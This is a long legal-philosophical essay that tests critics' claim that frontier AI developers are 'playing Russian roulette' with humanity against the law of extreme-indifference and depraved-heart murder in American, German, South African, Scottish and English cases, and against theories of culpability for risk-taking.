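# Extreme-indifference recklessness and the Russian roulette comparison for catastrophic technology

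## The accusation and the grades of blame it relies on

In American homicide law, extreme-indifference recklessness covers people who kill without meaning to, by taking a risk with someone else's life so large and so pointless that courts rank them with people who kill on purpose. The older name for the crime is "depraved heart" murder. The standard example is Russian roulette played on another person. Someone puts one cartridge into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a companion and pulls the trigger. Critics of the companies building frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, use this example to accuse them of doing to everyone alive what the player does to the companion. These companies hope to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, and some of their leaders concede that it might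 kill everyone.

### Who makes the charge, and against whom

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and the author of a leading AI textbook, made the comparison on 17 February 2026 at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. He told the news agency AFP that governments were allowing private companies "to essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", according to NDTV's *AI Arms Race Is 'Russian Roulette With Humanity,' Warns Top Researcher* (2026). Although the companies are the ones playing, Russell accused the governments of "a total dereliction of duty". He was fairly gentle with the executives. He believes each of them wants to "disarm" but cannot do so alone, because investors would fire anyone who tried.

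Russell's view of what the executives think is not quite settled. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reports his complaint that many in the race ignore or gloss over the risks, but also his acknowledgement that the heads of the big firms understand them. He leaned towards the second view in a podcast interview that Gardels recounts in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*. He said the chief executives themselves put the chance of extinction at 10, 20, 25 or even 50 per cent if they succeed in building AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people in every area), and he thinks they are "really quite terrified".

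That supplies the awareness that the charge of Russian roulette needs, but it takes away some of the indifference, though perhaps not all of it. A person can be frightened for himself and care little about anyone else, and a player who pulls the trigger to keep his job has still pulled it. Russell's executives do have a further excuse, which is that their rivals would carry on without them, so sacrificing their jobs would achieve nothing.

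Tam Hunt, a public policy lawyer and philosopher, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy had used the same image two and a half years earlier, in Nautilus' *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette* (2023). They applied it to the best case they could imagine, a "safer AI" whose makers had tried to instil benevolence in it. Even that, they wrote, was Russian roulette with "a live round in almost every chamber". They argue that controlling a superintelligence requires explaining its choices, predicting them, and verifying both the explanations and the predictions. In their view, nobody can explain current systems because they are black boxes. Nobody could predict a superintelligence's particular moves either, even knowing its goals, since that would take an equal intelligence. Without reliable explanations or predictions, there is nothing to verify. Hunt and Yampolskiy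 conclude that the control problem has no solution, that companies should have to prove their products safe, and that everyone should pause.

This argument is stronger evidence that the odds are unknown than that they are terrible. A revolver isn't full just because nobody can inspect it. The two authors need further evidence to show that "almost every chamber" is loaded, and they point to history, in which much stronger entities have generally crushed or subjugated the weaker ones they met. That is a reason to worry, but the comparison is loose because the weaker side had not designed the stronger one in any of those encounters.

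The charge has since also come from inside the industry. The researcher Jacob Coxon, who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and said that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026) reports the remark in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, a column that rejects the fear behind it. Unlike Russell, Coxon blamed the companies directly, saying that neither was acting responsibly.

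### Four grades of culpability

American lawyers have a scale for comparing the blame for a gamble of this kind with the blame for meaning to kill. It comes from the American Law Institute's *Model Penal Code* (1985), a template for state criminal codes. The Institute, a private body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, adopted the template in 1962 and later republished it with explanatory notes. It has no legal force of its own, but by 1983 thirty-four states had enacted new codes that drew on it to some extent. It offers legislators four defined states of mind to replace words such as "maliciously" and "wickedly", which, as Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* points out, have no fixed meaning. Each is a grade of culpability, a level of blame set by a person's state of mind when they act.

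Take a roofer who tips a load of old tiles off a house and kills a woman on the path below.

He acts with *purpose* if her death is his "conscious object," as when he dislikes her, waits until she is underneath, and tips the load to kill her. He acts with *knowledge* if he only wants the roof clear before lunch and would be glad if she survived, but sees her below and tips the load anyway, aware that the tiles are practically certain to kill her.

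He is *reckless* if he knows that people use the path, cannot see whether anyone is on it now, and tips the load without calling out. In the Code's words, he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", and doing so grossly departs from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. He is *negligent* if he never considers that someone might be below, although he should have been aware of the risk, as any reasonable roofer would have been. Under the Code, the first two roofers are guilty of murder, the reckless one of manslaughter, and the negligent one of negligent homicide. Murder is a first-degree felony, and negligent homicide is a third-degree felony.

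Two boundaries on this scale matter for the AI case. Knowledge differs from recklessness in how likely the person thinks the death is, and recklessness differs from negligence in whether he noticed the danger at all. Both boundaries depend on the beliefs of the person who acts, which is awkward for Hunt and Yampolskiy. Someone who shared their view of the chambers and went ahead anyway would be acting with something close to knowledge, and Russian roulette would be too mild a comparison. But a developer who puts the risk at 10 per cent does not share their view. If they are right and he is wrong, the gap between the two estimates can show at most that he should have known better. That is a charge of negligence, on top of whatever recklessness his own 10 per cent estimate amounts to.

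Recklessness also requires that the risk be "unjustifiable". Surgeons and bus drivers knowingly put lives at risk every day, but we don't consider them reckless for that alone. The Court of Appeals of Alaska gave the example of a rescuer who shoots at an attacking lion and hits the victim instead, in *Neitzel v. State* (1982), an appeal by a man who had fired a rifle around his girlfriend until one of the shots killed her. The risk to the lion's victim may have been enormous, but the purpose of the shot may still excuse taking it.

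### What extreme indifference adds

On the scale so far, a man who plays Russian roulette on a companion is only reckless. He need not want the companion dead, and with five chambers empty he cannot think the death practically certain. If the gun fires, his crime is manslaughter. The drafters of the Code thought that too lenient for some risk-takers, so they also classed a reckless killing as murder when it happens "under circumstances manifesting extreme indifference to the value of human life". The killer's state of mind is still recklessness, not a fifth category, and the jury has to decide whether he was reckless enough to belong with intentional killers.

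In the official commentary, which the Alaska judges quote at length, the drafters start from intentional killing. Except in cases such as provocation, a person who kills purposely or knowingly shows that someone else's life means nothing to him. Some people who only take a risk show the same thing, and the drafters saw no fair reason to grade them lower. They did not specify how extreme the recklessness must be. They thought further definition would not make the question clearer, and that jurors should answer it in ordinary language.

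Russian roulette became the stock example because it leaves so little to argue about. The player knows the odds exactly, nothing of value depends on the shot, and he has done nothing to make it safer. The Court of Appeals of Alaska compared the one-in-six risk from each pull of the trigger with the risk from a drunk driver going home after the bars close. The judges thought the driver's chance of killing or seriously injuring someone might be as low as one in a thousand and could still support a conviction for manslaughter. Murder requires a much greater risk. They held that roulette showed indifference because of the combination of extreme danger and a lack of social utility. The case most often cited for the point is *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a Pennsylvania decision about a game between two friends.

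In *Jennings v. United States* (2010), the District of Columbia Court of Appeals repeated a list that puts Russian roulette "with another person" alongside similar standard examples: firing into an occupied room, starting a fire at the front door of an occupied house, and selling undiluted heroin. The court also required that the killer was aware of creating an extreme risk of death or serious injury. Someone who should have seen the risk but did not is not a murderer on this theory, however great the danger.

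In the familiar form of Russian roulette, each player holds the gun to his own head, and the Alaska judges base their arithmetic on such a player. The phrase "with another person" marks the crime that interests lawyers, in which the victim is someone else. Russell's version involves both kinds of risk, because "every human being on earth" includes the people running the companies.

### Wrong, blameworthy or criminal

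"They are playing Russian roulette with us" can mean that the companies should stop, that the people who run them are about as bad as murderers, or that a court could convict them. These claims need different evidence, and a person can consistently accept one and reject the others.

Whether the conduct is wrong depends largely on the danger and the benefits, as well as anyone can judge them, while blame depends on what the person believed and cared about when he acted. Suppose the cartridge in the revolver is a dummy and the player does not know it. He has put nobody in danger, but his attitude to his companion is the same as that of a player with a live round, so we can hold most of the same things against him. Conversely, the head of an AI company might believe, honestly and on good evidence, that the risk was negligible, and be mistaken. Somebody ought to stop the project, but its head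 would deserve little blame.

A conviction requires more than blame. Under the Code, prosecutors must prove every element of an offence beyond a reasonable doubt, and one element of murder is a death. Until somebody dies, the nearest charge is reckless endangerment, which the Code makes a misdemeanor. It covers creating a serious risk to others, whether or not anyone is hurt. If humanity went extinct, nobody would be left to bring a murder charge.

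None of the critics above is asking for a prosecution. Hunt and Yampolskiy argue that building superintelligence is wrong and should stop. Russell mainly criticizes what governments have failed to do. Coxon comes closest to blaming individuals, though he speaks of companies. Some of the replies also discuss whether the gamble is a good one without addressing the gambler's state of mind. One example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's reply that superintelligence is more like risky surgery for a fatal condition.

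The comparison with Russian roulette is best suited to the question of blame, because the game is an example of a state of mind. The law is also most useful on this question, even to someone with no interest in putting anyone on trial. Judges and legislators have had to rank risk-takers against intentional killers in real cases, with years of prison depending on the answer, and they have worked out the distinctions in more detail than everyday moral talk. Their rules are still an imperfect guide to blame. The Code treats a drunk man as reckless even if he was too drunk to notice the danger, as long as he would have noticed it sober. The drafters defended this partly by arguing that courts would struggle to establish what he had foreseen when he started drinking. That difficulty is a sensible reason for a legal rule, but it has little bearing on how much the man is to blame.

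The judges in *Neitzel* said that jurors deciding how culpable a killing was should weigh the social utility of the conduct, the size of the risk, the defendant's knowledge of it and any precautions he took. For AI developers, it makes sense to begin with knowledge, because recklessness of any degree requires awareness of the risk. The evidence here is what they believe about the danger and what they have admitted. The next question is the size of the risk, which can't be calculated by counting chambers, as it can with a revolver. After that come the developers' reasons for taking the risk, whether the people exposed to it agreed, and whether the precautions show real concern for those people. The last question is who is responsible. It hardly arose in the Alaska case, where one man held one rifle, but AI development involves rival companies, thousands of employees, investors, and governments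 that could have stepped in, so the answer is not obvious.

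## How courts decide that a reckless killing is murder

Malone was seventeen and his friend William Long was thirteen. According to Quimbee's *Commonwealth v. Malone*, a case summary for law students, Malone and his mother were staying with Long's family. Malone got a revolver from his uncle, and Long took a cartridge from his father's room. Malone then suggested a game of "Russian poker", another name for Russian roulette. Long answered, "I don't care; go ahead", as quoted in Studybuddy Pro's *Commonwealth v. Malone*. Malone held the gun against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The third pull fired the cartridge, and Long died two days later.

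The jury found Malone guilty of second-degree murder, and the judge sentenced him to five to ten years in prison. On appeal he argued that the crime was only manslaughter because he had not meant to hurt his friend. He said he had put the cartridge in the chamber just to the right of the firing chamber, and Casebriefs reports that he testified he did not expect the gun to go off.

The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the murder conviction in *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946). Prosecutors had to prove malice, but not that Malone wanted Long dead or had any motive. The judges held that a person shows malice by deliberately committing an "uncalled-for act in callous disregard" of the harm it will probably do to others. Malone deliberately pulled the trigger. The act was uncalled-for because he had no good reason to do it, and harm was likely because, by the judges' reckoning, three pulls made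 a shot at least sixty per cent certain.

Malone also claimed that he expected no shot. Under the Model Penal Code, someone who truly believes that a gun cannot fire is not even reckless, because he is not disregarding any danger. The jurors may have disbelieved Malone, since Russian roulette depends on some chance of a shot. But Pennsylvania's judges did not always require actual awareness of the danger. In *Commonwealth v. Lovely* (1970), a man had pointed a loaded shotgun at a house and called for someone to come out. The court applied *Malone* to the killing that followed, on the ground that he "should have reasonably anticipated" that somebody would try to stop him and that the gun might go off. "Should have" is the language of negligence, and the court relied on it in part to decide a murder case.

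Nearly sixty years after *Malone*, judges in New Mexico heard almost the same explanation and reached a different result. Eighteen-year-old Scott Reed was watching a film with a fourteen-year-old friend when he put one bullet into a revolver, immediately to the right of the top chamber. He thought that made the gun safe, but pulling the trigger turned the bullet into line, and the shot killed his friend. A jury convicted him of "depraved mind" murder, a first-degree crime in New Mexico, and he was sentenced to life. In *State v. Reed*, Chief Justice Bosson (2005) reversed that conviction for lack of evidence but upheld another for negligent child abuse resulting in death.

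Reed said he was looking at the television and did not know his friend was in the way, whereas Malone pressed the gun into Long's side. New Mexico's test was also harder to meet. The killer had to know the act was greatly dangerous, and earlier decisions had described the necessary malice as something close to hatred or spite. Convictions there had generally involved danger to more than one person. An AI developer would easily meet such a test on the number of people endangered but would probably show no spite.

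### From the malignant heart to extreme indifference

The Pennsylvania judges took their idea of malice from William Blackstone, the English jurist whose *Commentaries on the Laws of England* appeared in the 1760s. Blackstone thought malice could be an evil design in general, the product of "a wicked, depraved, and malignant heart", without any ill will towards the person who died. One of his examples was a man who coolly fires a gun into a crowd. The man has no quarrel with anyone there and may not care who gets hit, or whether anyone does.

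Lawyers still use the example of shooting into a crowd. The drafters of New York's penal law listed it with leaving a time bomb in a public place and opening the lions' cage at the zoo. In one respect, it is a better model for the charge against AI companies than Malone's game with Long, because it endangers strangers who have not been consulted.

In English common law, murder was killing with "malice aforethought", a phrase that eventually had little to do with malice or planning. The Code's official commentary, excerpted in Open Casebook's *Homicide*, calls it an "arbitrary symbol" for four states of mind: intent to kill, intent to do serious injury, intent to commit a felony, and extreme recklessness about the risk of killing someone, which judges called a depraved heart. Pennsylvania divided murder into degrees in 1794 and reserved the first degree for killings such as poisonings, ambushes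 and deaths during a robbery. All other murder was second-degree, the offense Malone was convicted of.

The Model Penal Code dropped malice but kept extreme recklessness, in the "extreme indifference" clause of section 210.2(1)(b). The clause also lets the jury presume both the recklessness and the indifference when the killer was committing robbery, arson or one of a few other serious felonies. Otherwise the jury has to decide for itself, after the judge explains that a reckless killing is murder when the recklessness "can fairly be assimilated to purpose or knowledge" and manslaughter when it is less extreme.

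This means that one jury could convict of murder and another of manslaughter on the same evidence, and an appeal court could uphold both verdicts. It also means that nobody can look up the percentage of risk at which a reckless killing becomes murder.

The wording is also ambiguous. "Circumstances manifesting extreme indifference" could describe an event so dangerous and pointless that the killer's feelings hardly matter, or it could describe those feelings, with the circumstances only as evidence of them. In *State v. Davidson*, the Kansas Supreme Court said that the culpability for this kind of murder differs from the ordinary recklessness of manslaughter "in degree but not in kind". If that is right, enough recklessness amounts to murder, but if indifference is a separate attitude, no amount of recklessness might be enough on its own.

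### New York tries both readings

New York's statute, which uses the older word "depraved", requires that a killer recklessly create a grave risk of death "under circumstances evincing a depraved indifference to human life". For twenty-three years the state's highest court, the Court of Appeals, interpreted this phrase as describing the circumstances of the killing. It then overruled itself and held that the phrase refers to the killer's state of mind.

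The objective reading came from *People v. Register* (1983). After a day of drinking, Bruce Register took a loaded pistol to a crowded bar in Rochester, where he said several times that he was going to kill somebody that night. After midnight he fired at a man who was arguing with Register's friend, hit someone else by mistake, then shot his intended target in the stomach. As forty or fifty customers headed for the doors, an acquaintance named Marvin Lindsey walked past, and Register turned and shot him dead for no reason anyone could explain. The jury acquitted Register of intentional murder but convicted him of depraved indifference murder.

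Register's lawyers wanted the jurors to consider whether he had been too drunk to act with depraved indifference. Judge Simons, writing for a majority of four to three, held that depraved indifference was not a state of mind, so drunkenness could not negate it. The only mental element was recklessness, the same as in manslaughter. The circumstances of the killing raised the crime to murder, and the jury should judge them by "an objective assessment of the degree of risk". Manslaughter required a substantial risk of death, while murder required a grave one. Simons gave no figures for either, because the legislature had found that it could not define such risks precisely.

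The New York case closest to Malone's tested this reading in 1989. The defendant, a fifteen-year-old boy named Roe, was showing two younger boys his father's shotgun. He had three live shells and two dummies, and he loaded four of them without regard to their order. He then pumped one into the firing chamber and could not know which kind it was. According to the boy who survived, Roe pointed the gun at thirteen-year-old Darrin Seifert, proposed "Polish roulette", asked who was first, and fired. Roe disputed this version.

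The majority upheld his conviction for murder. They thought it made no difference whether a defendant gambled that a bullet would miss, as in the Rochester bar, or that the gun would not fire. After shooting Darrin, Roe had begged him not to die, sent for an ambulance and beaten his fists against the wall. The majority called this evidence of his emotional state "beside the point", because he was plainly reckless and the remaining question was how dangerous the act had been. Judge Bellacosa, the only dissenter, considered the case a textbook manslaughter. He thought recklessness should count as murder only when death was almost certain, and that Roe's horror was evidence against depraved indifference.

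Under the objective reading, which looks only at the degree of danger, shooting someone at close range easily qualifies as depraved indifference, even though such a killing is usually intentional. Prosecutors began adding a depraved indifference charge to ordinary murder cases so that a jury unsure about intent could convict on that charge instead. From 2003 the Court of Appeals started reversing these convictions. In one case, a man had shot his victim in the chest, then in the head, and then eight more times as the victim lay on the floor. The court reasoned that because he wanted the victim dead, he was not indifferent to whether the victim died.

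The change became explicit in *People v. Feingold* (2006). The defendant, an administrative law judge, tried to kill himself by sealing the door of his twelfth-floor Manhattan flat and turning on the gas. Some hours later a spark, apparently from the refrigerator, set off an explosion that badly damaged several neighbouring flats. He survived, and no one else was seriously hurt. He was charged with first-degree reckless endangerment, which has the same depraved indifference requirement in New York as murder.

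The trial judge found that the defendant had been "extremely reckless and foolish" because he was absorbed in his own troubles, not because he had no regard for other people's lives, but thought that *Register* obliged him to convict. Judge Smith, writing for the majority of the Court of Appeals, overruled *Register* and reduced the conviction to second-degree reckless endangerment. The majority held that a defendant could be guilty of a depraved indifference crime only if he did not care whether grievous harm resulted, and that the number of neighbours in danger did not prove this indifference.

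The majority did not excuse everyone who turns on the gas. Jurors can infer indifference from what a person does, and Smith accepted that another judge might have inferred it here, but the trial judge's finding about the lawyer's state of mind decided the appeal. Smith also agreed with the dissenting judges that it would be a "quintessential" case of depraved indifference murder if a man boarded an empty carriage and derailed the train to kill himself, and passengers in the other carriages died. The only obvious reason to treat that man so differently from the suicidal lawyer is that the danger to other people is harder to overlook.

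Under New York Courts' model jury instruction, *Reckless Endangerment in the First Degree* (2012), a grave risk is not enough, however grave it was. The defendant must not only be willing to take a grossly unreasonable risk with human life but also be someone who "does not care how the risk turns out". Roe would have a better defence under this instruction than he had in 1989, because his distress would at least be relevant. The defence might still fail, because a boy who is horrified after the shot may still have been indifferent when he pulled the trigger.

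### What it would take to catch a developer

Suppose the head of an AI company says publicly that his product has a ten per cent chance of killing everyone, and he keeps building it. The product then kills some people, but not everyone, and a court tries him.

On the objective reading, his own statement would be strong evidence that he was aware of the risk. His feelings would not help him, and the majority in Roe's case would have considered even constant worry irrelevant. The prosecutor would still have to show that the risk was grave and the circumstances wanton. A ten per cent risk is lower than the one-in-six risk of a single pull at Russian roulette, and much lower than the risk in Roe's case, which was at least one in two.

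A prosecutor would reply that an AI system could kill eight billion people, but the size of the population makes a failure far worse without making it more likely. In *Register*, the forty or fifty people in the bar made it more likely that a stray bullet would hit somebody. A juror could reasonably treat a ten per cent chance of killing everyone as graver than a one-in-six chance of killing one person, but *Register* offers little guidance on that comparison. Building an AI system is also not wanton in the way that shooting a passer-by is, if the benefits that developers promise are at all real.

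On the subjective reading, the prosecutor could prove a risk of fifty or even ninety per cent and still lose, because he would also have to persuade jurors that the developer did not care how things turned out. Efforts to make the system safer would now count in the developer's favour, and so would expressions of fear if jurors believed them. The Court of Appeals later applied this reasoning to a fleeing driver named Maldonado, who had swerved to avoid people before he killed one.

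*Feingold* itself would be of limited use to a developer. The lawyer with the gas stove escaped the more serious conviction because he was thinking about himself and, in the trial judge's view, not about his neighbours. The head of an AI company who gives interviews about human extinction has plainly thought about the danger to other people. He would have to argue that he cared about them and went ahead anyway, which is possible but harder to explain.

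In some states, a developer who sincerely denied that there was any danger could still be guilty of murder. In Massachusetts, the jury instruction *Murder in the second degree* covers someone who intentionally does an act that a reasonable person, knowing what the defendant knew, would have recognized as creating a "plain and strong likelihood" of death. A developer who knew the evidence could not escape this test by refusing to draw conclusions from it. But a ten per cent chance of death is probably not a "plain and strong likelihood."

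Neither New York reading is a perfect guide to blame. Under the objective reading, courts judge the act and can overlook the person's state of mind, which is how ten deliberate shots came to look like indifference. Under the subjective reading, they can favour a man who agonizes over a risk to strangers over one who takes exactly the same risk without concern. But critics who compare developers with a Russian roulette player are accusing them of an attitude as well as a dangerous act, so the question in *Feingold*, whether the person cares, is closer to that accusation.

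### The four factors in Neitzel

Alaska's judges told jurors to consider both the circumstances of the killing and the defendant's state of mind, rather than choosing between them. Stanley Neitzel fired a rifle around his girlfriend until he killed her. Witnesses could not tell whether he was punishing her for drinking his vodka, frightening her, showing off his aim or just having fun. The Court of Appeals of Alaska upheld his murder conviction and traced the crime to the common law, under which a jury could find malice in a heedless disregard of harm "foreseen as a likely possibility".

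The four factors in *Neitzel* separate extreme-indifference murder from manslaughter. They are social utility, the magnitude of the risk, knowledge and precautions. Magnitude covers both how bad the foreseeable harm is and how likely it is, so a jury in Alaska, unlike the judges in *Register*, has an express reason to consider how many people could have died. The factors were meant to explain the phrase "extreme indifference to the value of human life", not to replace it. According to *State v. Johnson*, a later Alaska case, the judges in *Neitzel* thought the phrase itself was enough to convey all of this to jurors.

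*Jeffries v. State* (Justice Eastaugh, 2007) shows how courts decide when the evidence is less dramatic. Michael Jeffries had drunk around twenty beers and was driving a friend home from a social club in Anchorage. At perhaps ten miles an hour, he turned left across an icy five-lane road, directly in front of an oncoming car. The car hit the passenger door and killed his friend. Jeffries had not been speeding or running red lights, and his lawyers described the manoeuvre as a badly executed left turn. The Supreme Court of Alaska upheld his murder conviction by three votes to two.

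The majority gave Jeffries no credit for the general social utility of driving, because he was very drunk and could have taken a taxi. They said this factor might have weighed differently if he had been taking someone critically ill to hospital. On the magnitude of the risk, an expert had testified that a driver with a little over half of Jeffries's blood alcohol level was twelve times as likely to crash as a sober one. Jeffries knew the risk unusually well, because he had six previous convictions for drunk driving and his licence had been revoked since 1989. He had taken no precautions, and he had ignored four court orders to report for treatment.

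Eastaugh wrote that strong evidence on one factor could make up for weak evidence on another. Jeffries's driving was less wild than that of most drunk drivers convicted of murder in Alaska, but he had more reason than most to know the risk. Eastaugh also relied on a leading treatise for the view that courts should judge risk by what a defendant ought to recognize from the facts he knows, not by abstract mathematical odds. This could matter a great deal for AI, because no one can calculate the odds of a catastrophe by counting bullets and chambers, as in Russian roulette.

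Justice Matthews argued in dissent that the legislature had wanted murder to cover only risks similar to the substantial certainty of death. He cited a senate committee's two examples, shooting into a tent and persuading a person to play Russian roulette. The second example weakens his argument because a player survives one pull of the trigger five times out of six. Legislators who considered that murder cannot have required anything close to certainty.

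These factors apply differently to an AI developer than to Neitzel or Jeffries. He can claim a large social benefit and can usually point to some precautions. The case against him rests mainly on the scale of the possible harm and on what he knows. Since a jury may let the factors offset each other, each needs separate evidence.

### The same shot in other countries

Suppose a player loads one cartridge into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, aims at a friend and pulls the trigger, hoping the chamber is empty. If the shot kills the friend, prosecutors in most American states would have a good case for murder. Elsewhere, whether the killing counts as murder depends on how broadly the law defines intent.

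In South Africa, murder requires intent, but this includes dolus eventualis, in which the killer foresees that someone might die and reconciles himself to it. The best-known case is that of the athlete Oscar Pistorius, who fired four shots through a locked lavatory door and killed his girlfriend, Reeva Steenkamp. In 2015 the Supreme Court of Appeal replaced his conviction for culpable homicide with one for murder. The judges held that he must have foreseen that whoever was behind the door might die, and that he had gambled with that person's life. The roulette player took a similar gamble, but he knew the odds.

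German courts use a similar test. A person kills intentionally if he recognizes that death is possible and accepts it, even if he would prefer it not to happen. He is only negligent if he seriously trusts that no one will die, and a vague hope is not enough. In 2020 the Federal Court of Justice upheld a murder conviction on this basis against a man who had raced another driver through central Berlin, at up to about 170 kilometres an hour, and killed a motorist. To be *Mord*, the German crime of murder, an intentional killing must also have an aggravating feature such as treachery or base motives. Without one, the roulette player would be guilty of *Totschlag*, the lesser crime of intentional killing.

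The German distinction between acceptance and trust could be decisive for an AI developer. A developer who puts the danger at ten per cent may sincerely say he trusts things to go well, but the court would want to know what his trust was based on.

Scots law still defines murder in language similar to Blackstone's. It includes killing with "wicked recklessness", which implies a disposition depraved enough not to care about the consequences. It is uncertain whether this covers a death in Russian roulette, although the description seems to fit. In *Purcell* (2007), where a driver had killed a child while fleeing from the police, the High Court held that the killer must also have intended some physical injury. A Russian roulette player who hoped the gun would not fire could argue that he intended none. The same court took a broader view in *Petto* (2011), when it treated deliberately setting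 fire to a block of flats as wickedly reckless although the fire-raiser had no wish to harm the neighbour who died.

In England the player would probably be guilty of manslaughter. Murder requires an intention to kill or to cause serious injury, and recklessness is not enough, however extreme. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man had lost his temper and killed his baby son by throwing him against a hard surface. The trial judge told the jury that it could convict him of murder if he had realized there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury. The House of Lords substituted a conviction for manslaughter because that phrase blurred the line between intention and recklessness. If a killer did not aim at death or serious injury, jurors may find that he intended it only if it was a virtually certain result of his actions and he knew that.

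A one-in-six chance of death is far from virtual certainty, so an English court could not convict the player of murder merely because he did not care whether his friend lived. The same would be true of a developer who thought extinction ten per cent likely and did not care. An English judge can still impose a life sentence for manslaughter, so the player might spend as long in prison as he would for murder elsewhere.

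## Why taking a risk might be as blameworthy as intending the harm

The drafters of the Model Penal Code trusted jurors to recognize which risk-takers are as blameworthy as intentional killers, but didn't spell out what the two have in common. Legal theorists and philosophers have tried to explain the similarity. Their disagreements matter for AI because they concern how to judge someone who takes a terrible risk while sincerely hoping that nothing will happen.

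Two gunmen each aim a six-chamber revolver at a stranger's head and pull the trigger once. The first has loaded one cartridge and spun the cylinder. He is playing Russian roulette for the thrill and hopes the gun won't fire. The second wants the stranger dead. He has grabbed a revolver that he knows holds one cartridge, but he has no time to check which chamber it is in. Both men put the chance of a death at one in six, so any difference in blame must come from something other than that probability.

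### Blame and the odds

*Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree* (Placani and Broadhead, 2021) calls the idea that blame rises with risk the "blameworthiness tracks risk thesis" and illustrates it with a ten-chamber pistol. If a death counts as −100, a shot with one bullet loaded has an expected value of −10 and a shot with five has −50, so the second is harder to justify. One pull of a six-chamber revolver with one bullet loaded has an expected value of about −17. If blame depended only on risk, Russian roulette would be about a sixth as bad as an execution, and the judges who call it murder would be badly mistaken.

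Placani and Broadhead doubt the thesis in some cases where people mean to do harm. In their example, Devin decides to blind his husband, Angel, by putting a chemical in his contact lens solution. The chemical he finds has a 10 per cent chance of working in one version and a 60 per cent chance in the other. They argue that he is equally to blame in both, because he made the same decision and would have bought the stronger product if he could. Their argument depends on Devin having no choice of chemical. If he had passed over the stronger one because of second thoughts, he would deserve some credit. The argument also depends on the view that luck does not affect blame, which they acknowledge some people reject.

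The law professors Larry Alexander and Kimberly Kessler (later Ferzan) described a similar case in 1997. Their "Cowardly Jackal" is an assassin who fires from so far away that he expects to miss. Ashton (2021) explains in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* that the assassin still intends the death if he happens to hit, since otherwise people could attempt long shots with impunity. Poor odds therefore do little to excuse the assassin in the park, though they may do more to excuse the player, who never wanted to hit anyone.

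### A risk taken for bad reasons

In *Crime and Culpability* (2009), Alexander and Ferzan argue that criminal law needs only one grade of culpability. People are culpable when they choose to impose a risk on others without good enough reasons, given the risk and the reasons as they saw them at the time. Such a choice shows insufficient concern for other people's interests.

Purpose and knowledge then become special cases of recklessness. Someone who acts with knowledge imposes a risk that he believes is close to 100 per cent, which very few reasons could justify. Someone who acts with purpose wants the harm itself, which is usually about as bad a reason as anyone could have. Negligence is not culpable on this view, because a person who has not noticed a risk has not chosen to impose it.

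Two examples that Ashton takes from English discussions show why blame has to depend on a person's reasons as well as the odds of harm. A man plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they are virtually certain to die if it explodes. A father throws his child out of a burning house, knowing the fall will cause serious injury, because the child would otherwise die in the fire. Both men foresee grave harm, but only the bomber shows too little concern for the people he hurts.

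The player takes a one-in-six chance of killing somebody for a moment's excitement. His reason is not much better than the assassin's, so on Alexander and Ferzan's theory he may be almost as blameworthy. That supports the American courts. But it is hard to see how anyone could decide how much weight to give probability against motive, and without that, nobody can show that a one-in-six risk taken for fun is as bad as causing near-certain death for insurance money. Their theory does at least explain why the two belong on the same scale.

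They also drop the Code's requirement that the risk be "substantial". A case in the philosopher Martin Smith's *Privileged worlds, additivity and maximal risk* (2026) suggests they are right to. Someone picks a revolver at random from a large pile in which only one is loaded, with a single bullet. He spins the cylinder, aims at an innocent person's head and pulls the trigger. With enough revolvers in the pile, the chance of a death could be as low as it is on an ordinary drive. Smith still finds the act abhorrent and thinks a bystander may use force to stop it.

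Smith argues that probability is not the only way to measure risk. On the "normic" theory, a risk is high if the bad outcome would need no special explanation, and a bullet in this chamber would need no more explaining than a bullet in any other. A simpler account is that the gunman shows insufficient concern. Driving somewhere serves a purpose that firing the gun does not, so the same tiny risk can be reasonable for the driver and outrageous for the gunman.

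That argument may be too quick. As *Conceptualising morally permissible risk imposition without quantified individual risks* points out, people drive, hold barbecues and walk "dangerous" dog breeds for trivial benefits they could easily forgo, even though someone might be badly hurt. If a craving for ice cream can justify the risk of driving, it is puzzling that the gunman's fun cannot justify an equally small risk. Alexander and Ferzan could reply that fun of this kind counts for nothing, but then they would be judging more than the size of the benefit.

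Their theory does have the advantage of using the person's own credence, his degree of belief that the harm will happen. Placani and Broadhead illustrate why this helps with the case of John, who holds a knife to Mary's throat. The statistical chance that he will hurt her depends on whether we classify her as a 34-year-old woman, a haemophiliac or a jujitsu expert, but it would be absurd for his blame to change with the classification. Asking how much danger John thought he was creating gives a single answer, which is especially useful with superintelligence because there is no obvious class of similar cases to count.

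### Not caring as a separate fault

Kenneth Simons, another American law professor, thinks that scales like the Code's mix up what a person believes with what he wants. In *Rethinking Mental States* (1992), he classes knowledge and awareness of a risk as beliefs. Purpose and culpable indifference, which means caring far too little whether someone gets hurt, are matters of desire. A person can be aware of a risk without being indifferent to it, as a mother may be when she races a choking child to hospital knowing she could hit a pedestrian. Someone can also be indifferent without being aware of any danger, as may be true of a man who tosses a bottle off a balcony without a thought for the street.

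This gives a more direct reason for ranking the player near the assassin. The assassin wants the stranger to die, and the player gives the stranger's life almost no weight. This reason also fits *Feingold*, where New York's judges decided that the test was whether the defendant cared.

The player hopes for a click, so he seems to care a little about the stranger. One way to address this difficulty is to judge his concern by what he was willing to give up for the stranger's safety. He could have spared the stranger all danger by giving up a few seconds' excitement, but he did not think the stranger's safety was worth that. Roe, the boy who begged Darrin Seifert not to die, may have been fond of him and still, when he fired, have cared less about his safety than about a game.

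Measured like this, indifference seems to be the same thing as Alexander and Ferzan's insufficient concern. In both cases, we infer what someone values from how large a risk he takes and how weak his reasons are. Simons disagrees with Alexander and Ferzan mainly about people like the man on the balcony, whom Simons can blame but they cannot.

Another worry, which Simons discussed in a 2002 article, is that courts would end up punishing people for bad character. Plenty of callous people obey the law, and nobody thinks they should go to prison for what they feel. A sensible answer is that the dangerous act itself must show the defendant's indifference. It is not enough that a callous person took a risk.

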